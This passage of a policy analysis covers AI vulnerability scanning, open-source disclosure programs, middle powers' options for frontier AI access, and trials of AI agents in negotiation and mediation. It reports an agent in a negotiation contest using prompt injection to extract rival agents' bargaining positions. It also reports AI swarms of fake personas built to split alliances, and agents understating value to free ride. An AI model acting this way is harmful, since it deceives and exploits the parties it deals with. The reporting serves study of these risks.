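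Maintainers' reviews, however, show that a report can be accurate without describing anything an attacker could use. In November the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that five were real but minor vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. wolfSSL, a cryptography library, received 74 reports. Only two were false, but just five led to entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

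Maintainers can't ignore the scanner, because it also found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours of receiving the report on 15 September and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out sooner.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, while still keeping serious ones private. Stenberg hopes that more people will help assess the public flaws, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them. In the terms of the earlier models, curl has given up secrecy for these flaws, a weakest-link task, to get more help with assessment, where contributions add up. A participant on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was tempted to go further and stop keeping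 any AI-found flaw secret, since others could easily find it too.

From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, will reach a 30-day deadline in 2028.

Waiting to patch a flaw is riskier when an opponent is likely to find it too, as with the flaws that NATO members save for attacks. If attackers have a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance that they still don't know about it is 70 percent after one month and 34 percent after three. But a disclosure deadline helps only if the maintainer can meet it. Otherwise, attackers learn about a flaw that has no patch. Anthropic says in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that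 it may extend a deadline by 14 days for maintainers who are making progress, and that it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

### Who pays and who decides

The main programs divide money and control differently:

| Program | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets access first | What others receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses the partners | About 50 partners, mostly large companies | Patches, and findings that partners choose to share |
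| Daybreak | OpenAI | OpenAI approves users and their level of access | Verified defenders | Patches, and protection through security companies' products |
| Patch the Planet | OpenAI | Maintainers set the priorities | Just over 30 open-source projects | Patches and testing tools |
| Alpha-Omega | AI and technology companies | The fund's managers | Projects that receive grants | More secure open-source software |
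| Akrites | Member companies, with seed money from Alpha-Omega | A shared response team, with maintainers in control of fixes | Maintainers of critical projects | Patches, released through the original projects |

Glasswing's partners had to keep what they learned inside the program until May, when Anthropic let them share findings and tools with anyone, subject to responsible disclosure, Quartz (2026) reported. Their patches benefited outsiders from the start, but a hospital that writes its own software could not learn from methods kept inside the program.

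Patch the Planet, Daybreak's open-source branch, deals most directly with the shortage of maintainers' time. OpenAI pays security researchers, many from Trail of Bits, to check reports, remove duplicates and test patches before a maintainer sees them. In the program's first week, the researchers worked with 19 projects and identified 51 issues, 19 of which already had fixes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. That is a fix rate of 37 percent within days, compared with Anthropic's 12 percent after months, though a small, intensive effort on willing projects should do better than mass reporting.

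Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, tries to stop companies from sending the same maintainer competing reports and patches. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Akrites will take over an important package as a last resort if it has no active maintainer. It invites organizations that contribute money or engineers to join, but non-members can use the resulting patches, so organizations still have an incentive to free ride. Large technology companies contribute anyway because their products depend on the same code, which fits Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that those with the most at stake contribute.

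Far more of the announced funding is for AI use than for people. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and donated $4 million in cash to open-source organizations (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). In March, seven companies and divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Akrites announcement gives no budget.

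Suppose an engineer paid $1,000 a day needs two days to check a flaw, fix it and release the patch. Handling the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws would then cost about $9 million, which the March grants could cover. Handling all of Anthropic's remaining candidates at the same rate would cost about $75 million, and other companies are also searching for flaws. Credits can reduce the cost if models write good patches, but at curl, people usually had to analyze the long reports and write the fixes themselves.

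Money also can't quickly produce people who know a project's code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said grants alone would not solve the problem and maintainers needed help processing reports. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US Congress fund this work in open-source projects and small utilities, which would spread the cost beyond companies that also sell the models.

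### Attacks on the commons itself

An attacker can also try to become a maintainer. XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, depended largely on one volunteer. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions, while other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that he was too slow. He eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

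Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. He published a warning on 29 March, before the compromised version had reached most stable Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

This attack was possible partly because the volunteer was exhausted, so a program that floods maintainers with reports may make the next one easier. Overloaded maintainers will find it harder to refuse offers of help, and attackers can use AI to produce years' worth of plausible contributions with little effort. Akrites could take over from exhausted volunteers, but its response team would then control many packages and hold details of unpatched flaws, making it a valuable target.

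The XZ case also complicates the advice to install every update immediately. Users of stable Linux systems were unaffected because those systems adopt new versions slowly, but this also delays urgent fixes. One compromise is to release small security fixes quickly once several people have reviewed them, and to hold back larger updates for testing. Attackers have since used the update system in other ways. The Atlantic Council article describes malicious packages that, in September 2025 and again in June 2026, copied themselves through the registries where programmers download shared code.

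### The open letter of August 2026

In late August, OpenAI and more than 150 other organizations called for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defenses. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks organizations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to make AI tools usable for small operators, governments to pay for defending essential services, and AI developers to provide access, money and training. It sets no targets or deadlines, so nobody can tell whether a signatory has done what it promised.

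The most concrete follow-up, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), came a week later. The company committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. U.S. water utilities, electricity operators, local governments and community banks get priority. OpenAI also began a pilot with the Multi-State ISAC, whose federal funding had ended the year before, and said that 2,000 organizations and workspaces already had approval to use Daybreak.

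All of this describes what OpenAI is offering. The letter itself proposes better measures, such as how many organizations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for them. The six-month target is also a concern, because players in the weakest-link experiments quickly reduced their effort once effort cost them something again.

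### Whether repair can catch up

Optimists think AI is helping to clear a backlog of flaws that built up over decades. The case of curl gives some support to the idea that a thorough search can exhaust a program's serious flaws. After the security company Aisle's AI tools and many other searchers had examined the code for a year, the November scan found nothing that the maintainers rated above low severity. But curl has an unusually active team, new code brings new flaws, and a clean result may only mean that one model has reached its limits. In Firefox, Mythos Preview led to the discovery of more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as an older model had found two versions earlier.

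Removing code that attackers can reach may be more efficient than fixing flaws one by one. Anthropic tried this approach on 25 projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In response, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, made a version that blocks people who haven't logged in from reaching about 20 percent of the code they could reach before. This protects users even from undiscovered flaws in that code.

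For open-source software as a whole, the 2026 figures support the pessimistic view. Each day, maintainers patched about three of Anthropic's findings while the models produced about 90 new candidates. Users also took longer to install patches, while attackers needed less time to exploit flaws. But many of the candidates are minor or duplicates, and so far attackers have used very few of the flaws disclosed this year. The optimistic view fits companies such as Mozilla, which can assign staff to their own code and send updates directly to users.

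The backlog could also be used for attacks. Anthropic has a list of up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that it hasn't passed on through its review process, and tens of thousands of unchecked candidates. A thief who copied that list would have zero-days that the maintainers don't know about, and a capability leader that turned hostile would already have such a list.

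## Estimates of what middle powers could build or borrow together

A coalition facing a leader with a stock of unpatched flaws would want AI that could find the same flaws first. Middle powers could run open-weight models, negotiate access to a leader's models or build a frontier model together. They could also gain bargaining power by specializing in something the leader needs. Most writers on these options care about economic independence as well as security, so their estimates often cover more than cyber defense requires.

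### Running open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest option for middle powers because someone else has already paid for the training. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that near-frontier Chinese models cost very little to obtain, and advises middle powers to adapt such models where they can do so securely.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimated that two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

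Testers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the leader's model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's can with a four-month lag (2^(4/4.7)), and 2.8 times as long with a seven-month lag. When the leader's model can do eight hours' work, the follower's can do about three to four and a half. The newest closed models have exceeded that trend. If the doubling time were three months, the leader's model could complete tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long with the same lags.

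An average lag can also hide tasks that the follower can't do at all. In the browser tests described earlier, Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so for about half the flaws. Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a flaw it can't exploit. These comparisons also include only models that outsiders can test, and a leader may have a better one that it keeps private.

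The supply of new open-weight models could stop. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, doubts that Chinese developers will keep releasing their best models once other countries depend on them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect security agencies to press developers to withhold models that could help build weapons. They add that some licenses already restrict use, such as the one for Meta's Llama, which prohibits most military applications. Developers can't take back a model that has been downloaded, but it would soon be out of date. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, then after a year without new releases, a follower that started four to seven months behind would be limited to tasks a tenth to a seventeenth as long as the leader's.

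### Negotiating access to a leader's models

Leicht recommends importing frontier AI under agreements between governments and developers that would cover both the state's own use and the terms offered to its companies. He wants these agreements to guard against three dangers. A supplier might raise prices, so buyers should be able to switch models easily. It might ration access when computing power is scarce, so buyers should use data centers in several countries. It might also cut buyers off entirely. Countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, so Leicht suggests running the most sensitive applications in secure domestic data centers and keeping a somewhat weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

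So far, developers have decided who gets restricted cyber models, sometimes after diplomatic talks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the UK AI Security Institute as well as to its first partners, which were mainly American, and offered the European Union access after talks. OpenAI agreed to give the European Commission access to its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most other governments and central banks had neither model.

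Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos to 15 countries in June without naming them. According to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, the Financial Times listed 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. India's government and technology companies had earlier talked with US officials about testing the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*.

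The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. It also leaves out Ukraine and every NATO member that borders Russia, unless one of these is the unnamed fifteenth country. Anthropic's choice of partners partly explains the gaps. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a company that makes widely used software could affect that many, but an attack on an Estonian water utility could not, because Estonia has fewer than 1.5 million people. Small states still benefit from patches to shared software, but those patches don't protect systems that only they use.

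Countries that had access learned in June that they might lose it with little notice. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

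Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Edwards (2026) reported in *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access* that these were selected US organizations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the suspension ended on 1 July, 19 days after it began. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

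A state in this position has little legal recourse. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, and a contract with a foreign government would not have allowed it to break US law. In a chapter on AI sovereignty, Chatham House, a London think tank, advises states that align with a superpower to sign agreements specifying when it may suspend access. Such an agreement would make a cutoff a diplomatic breach, but the superpower could still go ahead. Having another model ready is more dependable. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, but a broader order could have covered those too.

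### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues argue that states outside the United States and China could build a competitive model if they pooled computing power, talent and data. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of their case, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. If training costs $6.6 billion, ten equal partners would each pay $660 million. The finished model is a club good, but each member still needs chips to run it.

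The $6.6 billion is the *Blueprint*'s projection for a leading training run in 2028. It starts from $480 million in 2025 and assumes that costs grow 2.4 times a year. The result depends heavily on that rate. Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of 2 to 3.5 times a year for staying at the frontier, which would lead from the same starting point to between $4 billion and $21 billion. The *Blueprint* also projects $20.6 billion for a leading computing cluster in 2028. These figures cover one training run and one cluster, but a developer needs many experiments and often several large runs to keep up.

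Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, which he wrote after the June cutoff, estimates the cost of a whole project at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters, regions and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
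| Rented computing power and repurposed supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with early work | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centers might be far off, and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. At least one smaller figure looks too high. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of such salaries would cost at most $4.8 billion. Correcting this would lower the total by only about 1 percent, while halving the number of chips would lower it to roughly $355 billion.

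Leicht's cost estimate for chips and data centers is about 14 times the *Blueprint*'s estimate for a leading cluster. He assumes the project needs as much computing power as one major American developer has already scheduled, including enough for experiments and for its own coding agents. Abecassis and colleagues hope better methods will reduce the computing power needed, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the low cost figures often quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run.

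Both estimates are far below the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, about a sixth as much. But the companies' investment pays for more than one model, including data centers that will last for years and that they use to serve customers around the world and rent computing power to other businesses. A coalition that wanted a model mainly for defense could do without most of that capacity.

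### Computing power, talent and delay

Middle powers have little of the computing power such a project needs. The *Blueprint* cites Epoch AI's count from October 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The United States had 1,079,000, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Leicht's 3 million chips would be 38 times the six countries' total, even if each newer chip counted as only one H100.

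The *Blueprint* projected that five European "gigafactories" would supply more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would have been about a sixth of Leicht's requirement. But the European Commission did not open its tender for up to seven sites until 30 July 2026, and Brookings reports that the first are unlikely to operate before mid-2028. Both proposals also depend on buying American chips, which the United States could refuse to export.

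The evidence for the claim about talent has gaps. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who moved to American companies long ago, and citations don't show who would return or who can run a large training project today. Leicht wants about 3,000 technical staff, most of them from leading laboratories because they would bring unpublished methods. He expects acquiring methods this way to become harder as the laboratories restrict what each employee knows.

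Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model two years after launch, if things go well. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in that time. The coalition would therefore have to aim for a model far more capable than any available at launch, and defend itself with other models in the meantime.

The coalition would also have to stay together. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their security ties with the United States. He expects Washington to tempt individual members with data centers or exemptions from export controls. Separate deals of this kind break coalitions in the models of divide-and-rule. He proposes that members commit most of their money in advance and lose it if they leave.

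Abecassis and colleagues think that even a project that fell short of its goal would leave its members with skilled staff, good data and useful infrastructure, while Leicht calls it pointless to aim for anything less than the frontier. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a model behind the frontier won't be good enough, and if it doesn't withhold them, importing is cheaper. But a cutoff may last only weeks, as it did in June, and a model a few months behind would be valuable for cyber defense in that time. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht himself recommends keeping such a model as a fallback.

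### Leverage from the supply chain

The Chatham House chapter suggests that some states specialize in one part of the supply chain until others can't do without them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. A state with such a company could trade the company's products for guaranteed access to frontier models, but only if it kept the company. The chapter describes Britain's loss of the AI developer DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, as a strategic mistake.

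Leverage can weaken with use. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu favors small coalitions whose members provide different parts of the supply chain, so that no single state can easily coerce the others. Leicht would have such a coalition protect the joint model by threatening to withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory chips if the United States stopped selling the coalition processors. Brookings warns that treating these exports as leverage would invite a confrontation. US rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

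Even if middle powers could credibly threaten an embargo on lithography machines, it would work slowly. It would limit the chips a leader could get in later years, but the leader's existing data centers would keep running. Supply-chain leverage may therefore discourage a leader from cutting off access or starting a long conflict, but it can't stop an intrusion that takes hours.

### Signed money and declarations

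Many governments have called for cooperation, but none of the main initiatives so far combines several middle powers, a signed budget and a frontier model:

| Initiative | Participants | Money | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | EU institutions and member states | Up to €10 billion in public money, intended to attract at least €20 billion in private investment | Open tender |
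| Noetra, a Japanese project on AI for robots and industry | 44 companies and organizations | Members have invested, but Brookings gives no total | First major model planned for about fiscal year 2028 |
| Joint statement on controlling frontier models, autumn 2026 | 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland | None | A call to action |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | None reported | Agreement to set up working groups |

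Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats the joint statement, which Britain did not sign, as possible evidence that middle powers are building the networks they need. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain among the signatories of the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chain security. The European Commission was expected to join within a week, which would leave Canada as the only one of the three founders Leicht considers most likely that is still outside the agreement.

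The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a US initiative that may discourage members from building something of their own. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that Pax Silica signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings thinks China's new AI organization was the immediate target, but notes that the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

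Brookings estimates that even a joint effort limited to industrial and physical AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programs could plausibly provide tens of billions. It suggests covering part of the gap with purchasing commitments. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Guaranteed orders helped Airbus become a competitor to American aircraft makers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and did not make any single organization responsible for delivering a product, never produced a competitor to American cloud companies.

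### Whether deployment matters more

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that, for most purposes, using a near-frontier model throughout an economy matters more than owning the best one. It proposes that Britain and Canada share procurement, testing and staff, and later admit other allies. It concedes that some military uses may require the fastest models available.

The cost comparison supports them. One percent of Leicht's budget, $5 billion, would pay 5,000 engineers $250,000 a year for four years. They could check reports, repair shared software and help hospitals install patches, although a coalition would struggle to find that many people with the right skills. Chatham House's June comment also describes the link between building AI infrastructure and improving cyber defense as weak. It recommends that middle powers share information about threats, prepare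 joint response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc.

Leicht disagrees in *Import Imperatives*, arguing that a state needs AI about as good as its attackers' because small differences in capability may decide who wins. Which side is right depends on the flaw and on how quickly the defender installs patches. If everyone knows about a flaw, a better model adds little, and the defender needs to install the patch. But if only the leader's model can find the flaw, and the defenders' models are four to seven months behind, it stays open for about 120 to 210 days before anyone can report it. Closing the gap between the models would remove most of the exposure for an organization that takes the median 43 days to patch, but faster patching would help more at a hospital that takes 491 days.

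## Experiments and field evidence on AI as a coordination tool

Middle powers must agree on how to buy, build or deploy AI together before they can do so, and AI itself might make agreement easier. Organizing a common defense means finding partners, agreeing on terms, checking that members comply and acting together when an attack comes. Researchers have tried AI on small versions of these tasks, mostly with survey participants or with AI agents playing games, but none of the tests involved states or hospitals under attack.

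### What faster drafting saves

Suppose thirty members want to exchange warnings and patches. They need 435 agreements (30 × 29 / 2) if every pair signs its own, but only 30 if each member signs with a central hub. Suppose also that each agreement takes 8 hours of drafting and 12 hours of trust-building and approval. If AI cuts drafting time by 90 percent, to 0.8 hours, the total time per agreement falls from 20 hours to 12.8, or by 36 percent.

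| | Without AI | With AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 435 agreements between pairs | 8,700 hours | 5,568 hours |
| 30 agreements with a hub | 600 hours | 384 hours |

The hub alone saves 93 percent of the work, so members who want to reduce it would benefit more from setting one up first than from starting with drafting software. Even if drafting took no time, the saving would be only 40 percent, because the other 12 hours of work would remain. AI might reduce those hours or add to them. If officials needed 7.2 extra hours per agreement to verify messages and promises, the whole saving would be gone.

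### The case for cheap bargaining and its critics

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. Buyers have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, could do this at very low cost. An agent can negotiate with many parties at once and continue for months, because its time costs little. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a polluting factory. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

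The evidence on finding partners comes mainly from job markets. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job seekers did better when AI interviewed them, and another in which software that helped with application essays raised hiring rates. They also warn that when applying takes little effort, employers can receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. A well-staffed CERT that offered help could receive hundreds of polished requests, much as open-source maintainers received AI-written bug reports. Thirty states already know one another, so AI matchmaking would help them less than it would help a small hospital that doesn't know what assistance exists.

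Easier bargaining doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for them as a group, and finds that each would still gain by breaking a joint agreement even if negotiating took no money or effort. The two hospitals deciding whether to fund a warning service face the same temptation, so they would need a binding contract however easily their agents could negotiate.

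Agents could also ask members what protection is worth to them and divide the cost in proportion, as Olson and Zeckhauser propose for alliances. But members have reason to understate its value, and an agent that serves its hospital faithfully might recommend doing so. If both hospitals truthfully report that the 150-unit service is worth 100 to them, each pays 75. If one claims 51 while the other reports 100, the first pays about 51 (150 × 51/151). If both claim 51, the service appears to be worth less than it costs, and they don't build it.

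Agents also cannot take over all of the approval. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that agents make markets cheaper to use, but points out that somebody still has to evaluate, defend and take responsibility for what they produce. For example, a minister who signs a defense agreement has to answer for it even if software wrote the text quickly.

Krier also acknowledges that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, which the economist Daron Acemoglu has called the political Coase theorem problem. AI agents could draft a non-aggression agreement with a capability leader in seconds, but the other signatories would have no more reason to believe the leader's promise.

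### AI as a mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of AI as a mediator. In it, 5,734 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups, and the mediator was the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind.

Each participant first wrote a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the winners. Participants ranked these, criticized the favorite and voted again on revised versions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later article by some of the same researchers, credits most of the quality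 of the statements to the simulated election.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a small advantage over an even split. Groups also disagreed less after AI mediation, and the results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect Britain's population. But human mediators increased agreement by about as much, according to a forum summary of the trial, *Habermas Machine*.

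The bigger difference was speed. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a full round on one question still took about 15 minutes, because participants had to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) concludes that AI speeds up the mediator without reducing the work participants have to do. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would save more time, but it would be unclear whether a government is bound by what its representative accepted.

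*Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the machine's design overemphasizes agreement, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes similar criticism by the scholar Volpe. In a defense pact, a text that everyone likes may leave out who pays, as NATO's 2016 promise of "adequate resources" did. A mediator that searches for the most acceptable wording could produce more such promises, so members might tell it to reject any draft that doesn't give amounts and dates.

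The Habermas Machine tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight after participants had criticized its first statement. This might reassure small members of a pact, but it could also reward a member that holds out for special treatment. The participants had little reason to hold out, because they were discussing public policy and didn't have to pay for what they agreed on.

### AI agents that negotiate with one another

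Negotiators have something to lose, and several studies have let AI agents bargain for them. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents conducted about 120,000 two-party negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, and a job offer.

Friendly agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, but they got less from each deal than other agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal, but their deals were worth less to the two sides combined. The agent with the best combined score prepared at length before it made an offer. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked near the top for the total value of its deals, its own share and its counterparts' satisfaction.

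The agent that took the largest share for itself was the most worrying one for members of a pact. It used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other AI agents reveal their bargaining positions. The same trick could make a hospital's agent reveal which of the hospital's systems lack patches, or how little its director would accept to leave the pact. Members could protect themselves by giving agents only the information they need for the task. All the agents in the contest ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the results don't show how vulnerable today's models are to this attack.

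The contest also couldn't measure the advantage of having a better model, because everyone used the same one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) compared models in simulated purchases and found that people with weaker agents lost significant amounts of money to people with stronger ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls the evidence for this pattern early. It lists two proposed remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Members of a pact could adopt the first by having the hub supply the same agent to all thirty. Neither remedy would help much in talks with the leader, which has little reason to accept an equal opponent.

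### Checking that members comply

Agreements are worth more if members can't easily break them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents in a board game. An agent gives up a chip of the right color for each square it enters. It scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it never reaches the goal. On some boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs one of Red's chips.

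Suppose Red would finish with 70 points alone and Blue with none. If Red gives Blue one chip, Red falls to 65 and Blue gets 75, so Red has no reason to help. If Blue promises Red 10 points on arrival and keeps the promise, both gain, with Red finishing on 75 and Blue on 65. But Red has to give up the chip before Blue can hand over the points. In some versions of the game, agents could negotiate a contract that the software enforced. Wyse and colleagues report that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does. They tested six models on 80 boards, pairing each model with a copy of itself.

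The game resembles a strong member helping a weak one, but its software tracked every move and could transfer chips and points automatically. No authority has that much control over a sovereign state. A pact could get closer by having members pay a deposit that the hub returns if they install a patch on time, provided that the hub can verify the installation.

AI could help check whether members of a pact keep their promises by comparing those promises with the members' system records. But members may not want to hand over those records, because they show where a network is weak. Krier suggests that agents could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a hospital could prove that every server on its list runs the patched version without showing anyone the list. The proof wouldn't reveal servers that the hospital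 had forgotten or left off. An outside scan could find some of these, but not those hidden behind a firewall. There seems to be no published trial of such proofs in a defensive pact, so their cost and reliability there are unknown.

### Acting together

Even members who want to cooperate have to coordinate their actions over time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource that recovers only if they don't overuse it. In one scenario, the resource is the fish in a lake. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), in each simulation five agents running on copies of the same model alternate between fishing and talking for twelve simulated months.

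For example, suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish and whatever remains each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 15 in the first month, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, and taking 10 each in the second month empties the lake.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to work out the long-term consequences of what they took. It also describes work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences did better. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so newer ones may avoid this mistake. But an agent that understands the consequences can still decide to free ride. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent should put the interests of the person it acts for first. A hospital's agent that did so would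 have the same reasons as the hospital to let others pay.

GovSim's agents also had equal rights, unlike a coalition's members and leader. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* therefore adds an agent with the power to take everything left in the pool.

Many agents acting at once can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a creator whose agent receives a dozen simultaneous license requests. The agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, so all twelve buyers refuse. Something similar could happen if twelve hospitals' agents tried to hire the same emergency team during an attack. A rule agreed in advance, such as helping intensive care units first, would avoid the auction.

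### Ways to split a coalition

An opponent can use AI to make it harder for people to trust one another. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. One operator could use thousands of invented people to make a fringe opinion look popular, or to tell different communities different stories and keep them divided. Some operators might welcome exposure, because people who know about the fakes may begin to doubt real messages and accuse real people of being bots.

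A swarm of AI-controlled accounts could target a defense pact by posing as angry taxpayers in one member state and as citizens betrayed by their allies in another. This would matter most where one member's refusal can block a decision, as in NATO.

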